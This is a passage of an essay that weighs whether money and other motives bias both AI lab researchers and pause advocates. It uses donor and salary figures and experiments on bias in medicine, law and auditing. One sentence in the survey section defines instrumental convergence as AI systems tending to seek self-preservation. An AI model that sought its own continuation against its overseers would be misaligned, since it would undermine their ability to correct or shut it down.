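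MIRI's net assets fell from $29.6 million in 2021 to $12.4 million at the end of 2025, according to its *Independent Auditor's Report for 2025*, and it was spending about $7 million a year. So it asked the public for $6 million that December and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. The claim that MIRI's staff depend on donors who believe in the danger was therefore weak in 2024 but is much more accurate now.

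Yudkowsky joined the exchange to correct a reader who had explained his salary by saying that a donor wanted to make him rich enough to announce that AI wasn't dangerous if he ever came to think so. He said the donor had given him cryptocurrency once, outside MIRI, partly so that he would have savings and feel free to speak or change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he told its main financial supporter, who was paying for a rapid attempt to build advanced AI, that making such a system safe might be a serious problem. In the early 2020s he declared that technical safety research wouldn't succeed in time. He concluded that he would probably keep his job if he changed the mission again.

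The 2001 episode is impressive because he risked his only large source of money. But both times he became more worried about AI, so neither case shows what MIRI's current donors would do if he became less worried, which is what the critic asked about.

### What the founders of Mechanize stood to gain

Mechanize builds simulated tasks on which AI agents can practise and sells them "to the leading AI labs", according to its job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer*. A pause would hurt Mechanize even more than it would hurt a lab, because Mechanize supplies what labs need to train their next models.

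In August 2026, nine months after the essay, Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). The company had about 35 people (Dina, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, 2026). An equal split would give each of them $43 million, or about 71 years of Yudkowsky's 2024 salary. The actual split would be far from equal, because investors take a share and founders usually own much more than their staff. Google completed the deal by September, and Tamay Besiroglu has worked at Google DeepMind since August, according to Sina's *Google completes talent acquisition of Mechanize* (2026).

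Matthew Barnett, the essay's first author, had conceded in the comments that it was very implausible that money had much influence on Yudkowsky's views, and more plausible that it had influenced his own, since he stood to profit far more. But he said the idea that money had shaped his views didn't match his experience, because he had argued against AI risk and against a pause in hundreds of posts and conversations since at least 2023, and had no plans for a company until shortly before he started one. He added that an extra day's work on the business would do more to make him rich than an essay in favour of faster AI. Another reader answered that this only cleared him of deceiving others, since people who deceive themselves will often give up a lot to keep a consistent picture of who they are.

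Barnett's record is good evidence that his opinion didn't come from the company, though like Farida, he might now find it harder to give up. He argues in his essay that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks evidence, and his income doesn't affect whether that criticism is correct.

### Motives other than income

Donors can influence a group without threatening anyone's salary. An organisation that raises money to campaign for a pause will find it hard to publish a report on why a pause would fail. MIRI got about 60% of the $16.3 million in its latest round from Moskovitz, which would make most managers take his opinions seriously. But he is also an early investor in Anthropic, so his financial interest doesn't obviously favour what MIRI recommends. The largest donors listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also include three anonymous cryptocurrency investors, and outsiders can't know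 what they expect in return. Donor pressure is plausible here, but nobody has published an example of a donor changing what MIRI says.

Loyalty to a group, like friendship, can bias people for or against a pause. One pause campaigner complained that effective altruists give most status to technical safety work and reject a pause for fear of losing their access to the labs. If she is right, a young researcher in that community loses standing by joining a protest. Loyalty probably does more to explain why people stay in a pause group than why they joined.

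The wish to be proved right is a more serious problem for the best-known advocates. Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), and he has now co-written a book whose title is too absolute to retract in part. An author in that position might count every misbehaving chatbot as confirmation and dismiss the well-behaved ones as irrelevant. Barnett and colleagues make a similar accusation against him and Soares, saying they have treated each new kind of AI system as consistent with a theory that didn't predict it.

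Yudkowsky's motive to be proved right has a limit, since a catastrophe would leave nobody to admit that he was. He can still hope that experts accept his view before then. That hope could bias how he reads the evidence, and working for a different employer wouldn't remove the bias. Lab leaders who have publicly promised that they can build AI safely have the same problem.

Dislike of change explains support for a pause least well among advocates who work on AI. Yudkowsky began his career trying to build human-level AI and turned to its dangers later, according to Transformer's *Book Review*. He and Soares also favour making people more intelligent, which someone who dislikes change would be unlikely to want. A reader who had studied cognitive biases for years wrote that many people who fear AI are technology enthusiasts. He was tempted to overrate any argument that AI was safe because he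 wanted it to cure diseases and save the people he loved, so on his account wishful thinking would push him away from a pause. Dislike of change may explain more about members of the public who sign a petition because the world is moving too fast, and surveys of general support for a pause could include many such people.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the counter-accusation in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed in 1983 that two groups benefit when a state bans Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support the ban because they believe drinking is wrong, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Bootleggers support it because closing the legal shops for a day brings them customers.

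Andreessen applied the distinction between Baptists and bootleggers to AI. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are company leaders who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He warned that the bootleggers usually win. Many apparent Baptists are bootleggers too, he said, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them to spread alarm.

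Calling paid pause campaigners bootleggers blurs a useful distinction. Yandle didn't count a salaried Baptist minister as a bootlegger, because the minister would earn the same whether or not liquor shops opened on Sunday, while a bootlegger profits from the law itself. A pause campaigner is paid while people are afraid and there is no pause, and her donors might decide the job was done if governments agreed to one. She therefore has a financial reason to exaggerate the danger but hardly any to want a pause. A leading lab, by contrast, could profit from a pause for as long as it lasted.

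Andreessen has a large interest of his own. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, which would struggle under strict licensing. In March 2026 it led a $43 million investment in Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). Deeptune's business is close to Mechanize's and would suffer from a pause in the same way. In 2025 the firm also helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

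But Andreessen's writing suggests that he is doing more than protecting his investments. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published four months after the first essay, argues that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls this a form of murder. By his own scheme, he is both a Baptist, who believes in the cause, and a bootlegger, who profits from it. So are many people at the labs and, on a smaller scale, Yudkowsky. The scheme can help predict which laws will pass, but it can't settle whether they are good laws, since bootleggers profited from Sunday alcohol bans even though alcohol does kill people.

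### Why believers do most of the work

Nearly all the detailed writing in favour of a pause comes from people who care deeply about it, and many of them earn their living from it. An opponent could treat this as evidence of bias. A critic of effective altruism who is also sceptical of AI risk gives a more ordinary explanation, which he calls a motivation gap.

Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone has good reason to change career, raise money and prepare answers to every objection. Someone who reads the same arguments and finds them unconvincing goes back to other work. He compared this to religion, where missionaries go from door to door and hardly any atheists would do the same. Someone who decided whether God exists by judging the people who came to the door would become a believer, whether or not God exists.

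The few skeptics who bother to argue against the danger of AI usually have some other motive, such as anger, politics, money or the fun of an argument. Their criticism therefore tends to be ruder and less careful, and believers wrongly take this as a sign that there are no good objections. One writer estimated in 2024 that AI safety had about half a billion dollars in funding, while groups devoted to doubting the danger had almost nothing. He expected companies to start funding skepticism once regulation threatened their profits.

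The more motivated side can still be right. People who feared for the ozone layer worked harder than those who didn't, and the ozone layer really was thinning. Paid believers wrote most of the case for a pause, but one would expect that whether the case is good or bad. Readers should therefore give less weight than they otherwise would to both the amount of that writing and the writers' salaries.

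One reply to this argument was that much of the early work on AI risk earned researchers neither money nor respect, which suggests that curiosity can motivate people as a salary does. That is true of the early years, but it is consistent with the argument, since people that curious about a danger mostly believed it was real.

One way around the gap may be to pay people who had no prior interest in the question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and asked them to study AI risk and debate it with people who were worried. Afterward, the superforecasters' estimates of the danger were much lower than the worried group's. This is some evidence that belief in the danger depends on who chooses to study it. However, superforecasters in the institute's earlier tournament had badly underestimated how quickly AI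 would improve at mathematics, so having no stake in a question doesn't make someone good at answering it.

### Where the symmetry holds and where it fails

The sums at stake are very unequal. The Future of Life Institute, one of the larger groups that have called for a pause, had total revenue of $21.3 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. That is less than half the value of the company stock that the average Anthropic employee held at the listing.

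Comparing dollars exaggerates the difference, though, because money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of what a person can spend, so that each halving hurts equally. Suppose that a coordinated pause cuts a lab researcher's $10 million fortune by a fifth, while a campaigner who loses her job has to take another at half the pay. The researcher loses $2 million and the campaigner perhaps $75,000 a year, but the logarithms give the opposite ranking:

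ln(0.8) = −0.22 for the researcher, and ln(0.5) = −0.69 for the campaigner

On this measure, the campaigner's loss is about three times as large as the researcher's. The researcher would have to lose half her wealth to be hurt as much.

Whether the campaigner would lose half her pay depends on what other jobs she could get. People with technical skills have excellent options. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, compares lab salaries to those of professional athletes. A MIRI researcher who could get such a job gives up money every year she stays, so her income is a poor explanation for her views. But a protest organiser or fundraiser with no technical training may have nowhere else to earn as much, and the critic's argument about transferable skills applies better to her than to Soares.

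Whether the belief came before the income hardly distinguishes the two sides. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before he earned $600,000, and his pay in 2014 was still $103,120. Barnett opposed a pause before he had a company, and Carlsmith published his views before he had any Anthropic equity. All three can say that money didn't create their opinions, but none of them can show that it hasn't helped to preserve them. For most junior staff on either side, nobody has published these dates.

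A pause advocate's job depends more on her stated position than a lab researcher's does. Lab researchers who call for a pause can usually keep their jobs, as Leo Gao and Micah Carroll did at OpenAI, but a campaigner who announces that a pause would be a mistake can't expect to go on running a pause campaign. In an earlier example, a lab researcher who spoke out for a pause faced an expected loss of $10,000 in unvested equity. If a campaigner earning $150,000 a year had a 90% chance of losing her job for recanting, and would then need six months to find another, her expected loss would be $67,500, nearly seven times as much. So advocates may be under more pressure than lab staff about what they say, even though lab staff with large equity holdings have more reason to hope that a pause is unnecessary.

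Pause advocates' own motives do less harm when everyone can see them. Readers don't expect a neutral opinion of pausing from a PauseAI organiser, but Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to trust their judgement as researchers of the danger. They have the same kind of conflict of interest as a lab safety researcher, and their salaries are the smaller part of it. The larger part is that they have spent most of their working lives arguing that AI will kill everyone, and would have to admit a very public mistake if they came to doubt it.

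## What studies in medicine, law and auditing show about money and judgement

Both accusations assume that a personal stake distorts judgement when the evidence is ambiguous. Nobody has tested this on AI safety researchers, but there is a large literature on similar conflicts of interest among doctors, lawyers and auditors. Much of it compares people who already have financial ties with people who don't, so selection could explain the differences. A smaller number of experiments rule out selection by assigning people to a side at random.

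### Doctors and drug companies

In the mid-1990s, doctors disagreed about whether calcium-channel antagonists, a class of heart and blood pressure drugs, were safe. For *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998), Stelfox and colleagues collected 19 months of medical journal articles on the controversy. They sorted the authors by their position on the drugs' safety and asked them about their financial relationships with drug companies.

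| Author's position on the drugs | Tied to a maker of these drugs | Tied to any drug company |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 96% | 100% |
| Neutral | 60% | 67% |
| Critical | 37% | 43% |

These figures could mean that money persuaded the doctors, or that the companies hired doctors who already liked the drugs. Suppose that 100 doctors support the drugs and 100 criticise them, and that the makers then give consulting work to 96 of the supporters and 37 of the critics. The percentages would match those in the table, even though no doctor had changed her mind.

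The table is evidence against the idea that rival companies paid for the criticism. Only about 6% of the critics had ties to another drug company but not to a maker of these drugs. More than a third of the critics had financial relationships with the makers of the drugs they criticised, much as Leo Gao called for a slowdown while working at OpenAI.

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, similarly compared 106 reviews of the published research on second-hand smoke. The reviewers had much the same evidence. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the reviews didn't explain the difference.

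In this case there is direct evidence of selection, because lawsuits later forced the tobacco companies to release their internal documents. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how the industry's lawyers looked for academics who were already sympathetic and refused to fund any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. The money may also have changed some minds, but the companies could have got most of the reviews they wanted just by choosing sympathetic authors.

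The largest body of evidence concerns clinical trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

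Lundh and colleagues could not trace this gap to careless methods. The sponsored trials did as well as the others on most of the standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug. The researchers concluded that these checks miss an industry bias. But companies decide which products to test and may pay for a trial only when earlier results look promising, so part of the gap could come from companies testing better drugs.

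That explanation doesn't fit another of their results. In six of the papers, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results 0.83 times as often as in independent research. Choosing promising drugs would improve the results, but it wouldn't make the conclusions fit them less well. A sponsor might still have picked authors who were already inclined to read results generously.

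The gap between sponsored and independent trials is much smaller than the gaps in the two studies of opinion. A trial's data limit what its authors can plausibly write, while someone commenting on a disputed drug has much more freedom, as does a researcher asked whether to pause AI. But a company can also choose commentators by their opinions more easily than it can choose trials by their results. The bigger gaps in the opinion studies might therefore reflect more selection, more influence, or both.

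Treatment guidelines, in which expert panels advise doctors on what to prescribe, may be closer to advice about a pause, but the evidence there is weaker. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review that found favourable recommendations 1.26 times as likely where there were conflicts of interest. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the result is consistent with no effect.

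### Giving people a side at random

An experimenter can separate influence from selection by assigning stakes at random. If a coin toss decides who represents the plaintiff in a lawsuit and who represents the defendant, the people on the two sides will have started with the same opinions on average. Any later difference that is too big to be chance must come from the role. Doing the same in the pause dispute would require deciding at random whether someone like Farida gets her job at the lab.

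In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Each student represented either the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, or the driver, and had half an hour to reach a settlement while legal fees mounted. Before negotiating, the students guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded. A close guess earned them money or marks towards their grade.

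In the 26 pairs who got no further instructions, the motorcyclist's side guessed an award $21,783 higher on average than the driver's side did, although both had read the same pages a few minutes earlier. The actual award was $30,560. The researchers asked the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The average gap between their guesses was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and 96% of them settled, compared with 65% of the pairs who made no list.

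In the researchers' earlier work, telling participants about the bias did not help. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

The bias also depended on when people learned which side they were on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the same group, joined by Colin Camerer, told some participants their side only after they had read the file. These participants showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily. This suggests that people who already have a side pay attention to testimony that helps them and overlook the rest. Piotr reads this way when he looks for a flaw in each proposal to enforce a pause.

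Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated that experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, people who knew their side before they read the file settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller, so the original estimate was probably too large.

But biased reading can't be the whole explanation. In a mock Supreme Court hearing, law students drew their sides at random and then predicted who would win the real case. More than half of those who argued for the petitioner, the party that had brought the appeal, expected the petitioner to win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those on the other side. The difference was even bigger among students who learned their side half an hour before the hearing than among those who learned it five days before, when they hadn't yet read any of the law. Asking students to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect. Preparing an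 argument and delivering it aloud may be enough to make people believe it, which would affect both a lab's spokespeople and pause campaigners.

Wanting one's side to win also seems to bias judgement. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes a study in which people investigated an accusation of cheating on behalf of either the university or the student. Although instructed to be fair and objective, they judged in favour of their own side and came to want it to win. In a follow-up study, the people who wanted this most were also the most biased. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts that pattern, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much people wanted to win, and people may have started wanting their side to win because they had already decided it was right.

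### Auditors and their clients

Auditors are in a similar position to lab safety researchers, because the company whose accounts they check also pays for the work. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had.

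In one experiment, auditors working for a company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for an investor. The client was imaginary and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors also had good reasons to be careful, since the consent form they had just signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that collapsed after an auditing scandal. The effect was modest, though, and when the auditors worked out their own figures for the same accounts, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

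To test whether money was responsible, Moore and colleagues ran an experiment with 112 members of the public, who played the buyers and sellers of a company and their advisers. Each adviser gave a public opinion of the company's value, which the buyer and seller both saw, and a private one, which only the experimenters saw. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private figure came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million.

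The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups would have earned more by being accurate, so they apparently believed their valuations.

How advisers were paid had no significant effect on these private figures. Some got a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some could earn a bonus if the client gave them more business. Those on the flat fee were also biased, although they had no financial reason to favour anyone. In another experiment every adviser got the flat fee, and the two sides' private valuations still differed by more than $5 million. Some of these advisers spent a few minutes getting to know their clients and others never met them, but this made no significant difference either.

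If the same is true at AI labs, Adam Scholl's proposal that staff should refuse equity would do less than he hoped, because a researcher with only a salary would still be on the lab's side. But these experiments are weak evidence that money doesn't matter. Each had only 56 advisers, divided among six groups, and could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The payments were also tiny. An adviser who shared in the client's gains got 50 cents for every $1 million on the price, so shifting the price by $4 million would have earned her $2. That doesn't show how she would behave with $10 million in stock.

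### Why people miss their own bias

Moore's advisers knew that their role might have affected them. In the experiment on pay, they rated its influence at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. But they badly underestimated its size. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, when those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. The advisers also overestimated their own accuracy. In the experiment on personal relationships, 57% of them bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the experts' estimate, but only 25% of the figures were.

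Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, a name Pronin, Lin and Ross gave it in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each one. The students' mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

Stanford students might really be less biased than most people, so another study by Pronin and colleagues tested whether they would recognise a bias they had just shown. The study asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The next page explained that most people do this, and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 said they had rated themselves too generously, and 13% said they had been too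 modest.

In a third study, pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In most pairs, the student told she had done well considered the test more valid than her partner did. Pronin and colleagues asked the students in those pairs how much the scores had influenced their opinions of the test. The students saw more influence on their partner than on themselves (4.30 versus 3.57 on a seven-point scale).

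These results greatly weaken the testimony of the Anthropic employee who couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued for something that would cost the company money. They would equally weaken a campaigner's assurance that she doesn't want to be proved right. Carlsmith and Barnett were more candid, since both admitted that money might have affected their views. But the advisers in Moore's study also admitted to some bias, and their valuations were still biased.

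Pronin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people exaggerated how much self-interest drives others' decisions. A pause advocate may therefore be right that a lab researcher is biased and still overestimate money's influence, and the lab researcher may make the same mistake about the advocate.

### Industry money in AI research

Studies of industry money in AI research have mostly counted financial ties without comparing the opinions of people who have them and people who don't. Abdalla and Abdalla examined the computer science faculties of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. When they also counted past jobs and graduate fellowships, the figure rose to 84%. By that broader count, 32 of the 33 professors who had published on the ethics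 of AI had financial ties to these companies.

The true percentages may be lower, because more than 100 other professors had not published enough information to classify. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that such funding distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to, but they did not test whether the funded professors reached conclusions that suited the companies. Such a test would have been difficult among the ethics researchers, because the comparison group had only one person.

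More recent counts cover many more papers but have the same limitation. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged direct industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding. Companies may fund important work, or their funding may attract attention, but the difference doesn't show whether the papers were biased. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, and takes no position on whether this is a problem.

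*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring an effect. It examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20% of the papers revealed such ties. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This pattern suits the companies because it directs attention to users rather than the product.

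Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove industry money caused the pattern. They also found that a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the industry support, measured in years. The companies may therefore have kept supporting a few researchers whose interests already suited them, which would skew the field without changing anyone's mind.

Something similar could happen in AI safety. If labs hired hundreds of people to make the next model safer and hardly anyone to work out how governments could enforce a pause, the public would learn much more about safer models than about workable pauses, even if every paper were honest and competent. With so few attempts to design a pause, people might conclude that it was unworkable. Nobody has published a count that would show how far this has already happened.

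### Applying the results to lab equity

The experiments are good evidence that people lean towards their own side on ambiguous questions, even when they were assigned that side at random an hour earlier and would earn a little more by being accurate. They support the premise about judgement in both accusations, since a pause campaigner has a side as much as a lab researcher does. They give less support to the idea that equity is what distorts lab researchers' judgement, because the people in these experiments were biased with hardly any money at stake.

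No study has measured how lab equity affects opinions about a pause, and the effect can't be calculated from studies of other professions. Suppose 60% of a lab's safety researchers would oppose a pause if they had no stake in it. In the auditing experiment, working for the company raised the auditors' approval rate from 21% to 29%, an increase of 8 percentage points, or a factor of 1.38. Adding 8 points would put opposition at the lab at 68%, while multiplying by 1.38 would put it at 83%. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either figure, or to think the truth is near one of them.

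The effect at a lab could well be larger than in the experiments, because millions of dollars are at stake over several years and nobody pays researchers a bonus for being right about a pause. It could also be smaller, since safety researchers have had far longer to think about their question than the business students, and outsiders regularly criticize their arguments. But expertise may not protect them much. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of the same bias in experienced trial lawyers and in professionals who negotiate teachers' contracts.

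The participants who read the lawsuit file before learning which side they were on showed no bias. That is mildly reassuring about people like Farida, who formed their views before they owned shares. But the participants had all the evidence before they learned their side, whereas the evidence about AI keeps changing, and Farida will already be a shareholder when she reads each new proposal for a pause.

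## How to tell whether an incentive has changed an AI researcher's view

An observer who wanted to know whether Farida's shares have changed how she reads those proposals would have to compare her with a version of her who never took the job. That comparison is impossible, so every test needs a substitute, such as someone with a different employer, a colleague with less stock, or Farida herself before she joined or after she left. Each substitute also differs from her in other ways, and those differences can hide the effect of an incentive or make one appear where there is none.

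### Comparing researchers by employer

The easiest test is to ask people inside and outside the labs the same question. If lab incentives affect views, lab staff should be less worried about AI, or less keen on a pause, than outsiders who know as much. But the same gap could appear because less worried people are more likely to join labs, or because lab staff see new models first and so have different information.

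*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts by email and got 111 replies from 1,090 invitations. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of the statements.

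| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The academics' average in the first row was close to industry's, though few academics own shares in a lab, so the row is weak evidence that industry money makes people complacent. The industry averages also seem to come from only 14 people, since each is a multiple of 1/14. With so few people, chance would typically shift the gap between industry and academia by about 0.36 points, and the actual gap is 0.30. Industry staff also disagreed most with the claim that safety work wastes time, the statement that bears most directly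 on a company's costs.

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be chance, even though the safety averages seem to come from only seven people. Selection easily explains it, because most of the safety researchers had taken part in one Cambridge fellowship for people who want to work on AI risk. Knowledge may explain some of it too. Field found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, and that the people who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. The survey can't show how lab pay affects researchers' views, because a safety researcher at Anthropic would have ticked the same box as one at a charity.

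In 2021, a MIRI employee did separate some answers by employer, in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. He asked 44 people who studied long-term AI risk how likely it was that AI systems would ruin humanity's future by not doing what their developers intended. The five from MIRI gave an average of 80%, and those from OpenAI about 21%. We would expect that gap if either accusation were true, or if people's views affected where they worked. Nobody gave DeepMind as an employer, and 17 people gave no employer.

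The differences between researchers' views in one interview study are hard to explain by lab money alone. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of 182 invited researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and nine were academics. Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research by itself. The academics were more doubtful about this, and more sceptical that it would lead to explosive progress.

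Of the 25 participants, 20 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. If their employers' interests had led lab staff to play down danger, they should have been the ones who doubted that progress would be explosive. But some sceptical participants said that labs have a reason to exaggerate what their models will soon be able to do, because they depend on investors. A belief in explosive progress is therefore as consistent with that incentive as with sincere alarm. It would be more useful to ask whether developers can make such AI safe without a pause, if it is coming.

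Academics have incentives too. One PhD student said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought academics might fear for their funding. Others said "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs, which is another selection effect.

Field and colleagues came closest to asking about a pause when they asked about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Participants were divided. One lab researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that companies were complying, and another warned that a fixed threshold could do harm by banning future progress. Both opinions suit the researchers' employers, but a former lab researcher also thought fixed red lines were too rigid, and a nonprofit researcher preferred mandatory reporting.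 The lab researchers could therefore have had the same objections even if they hadn't worked for a lab.

With groups this small, even a large split would be weak evidence. If six of the seven lab researchers (86%) and four of the nine academics (44%) had opposed red lines, for example, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in seven. The people who agreed to an interview may also differ from the 157 who didn't. Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, to classify participants' positions on red lines from the transcripts.

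The best published comparison on pausing itself is an older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023). In the spring of 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts whether labs should adopt each of 50 safety practices, and 51 replied, including 25 lab staff. On a scale from −2 to 2, lab staff gave pausing development after detecting dangerous capabilities an average of 1.4, and everyone else gave it 1.9. Yet lab staff were the most supportive group across all 50 practices, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia.

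This pattern fits the subtler accusation, that lab staff welcome safety measures but are less keen on the one that would stop their work. However, the gap on pausing was not statistically significant, and among 50 practices, a few gaps like it would probably appear by chance. An average of 1.4 is still solid agreement. Nobody seems to have published a newer survey that breaks down opinions on a pause by employer, although lab staff have far more money at stake now than they did in 2023.

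A little evidence comes from a question on which the AI industry's financial interest is more obvious. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public. The gap is in the direction you would expect from self-interest, but it is small.

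### Before and after joining a lab

A researcher's own earlier writing is a better guide to what she would think without the incentive than another person's writing, because her character and education stay the same. If working at a lab changes researchers' minds, their support for a pause should fall after they join. Joe Carlsmith's essays from before he joined Anthropic would make a good baseline for comparison with his later views.

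News could also reduce researchers' support for a pause after they join AI labs. Suppose 60% of a group of researchers supported a coordinated pause before they joined labs and 45% did two years later. If support among similar researchers who stayed outside labs fell from 60% to 50% in the same period, only 5 of those 15 points could be due to the job. Even those 5 points might have another cause, since someone who is already losing faith in a pause is more likely to accept a lab's offer. The comparison can also miss a real effect, because a researcher who hopes for an offer may soften her views before she applies. What she wrote before joining would then already reflect the incentive.

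The statements needed for this test are in blogs, forum posts and old papers, but nobody has collected them. A research team could remove the dates and employers from several hundred statements and ask readers to score each one for its support of a unilateral or a coordinated pause. The team would have to leave out most researchers, because they rarely write in public. It would also have to allow for company rules on what staff may publish, which can change what a researcher writes without changing her opinion.

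### After leaving a lab

A researcher who leaves a lab loses her salary and daily contact with colleagues, but she may keep her shares. If the job was distorting her judgement, her opinion should change after she leaves.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the best-known case. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay for six before any stock vested. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had been at their companies for years and presumably kept their vested stock. Coxon said he had nothing more to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation, so his warning can't have been a way to raise the price of his own shares.

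He did still own equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a critic might suspect him of helping a rival. But he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*), and an industry-wide slowdown would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI equity too. He was also fair to Anthropic, telling Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

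Coxon is therefore a credible witness, but his case doesn't test whether opinions change after people leave, because he resigned over a view he already held. It does show that four months at Anthropic and the prospect of equity didn't change one worried researcher's view or keep him quiet.

Shaya Zarkesh's account is closer to the evidence needed for the test. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He quit about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* on November 26, 2026 (updated December 1). In the letter, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he had doubts while he worked at Anthropic but "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left".

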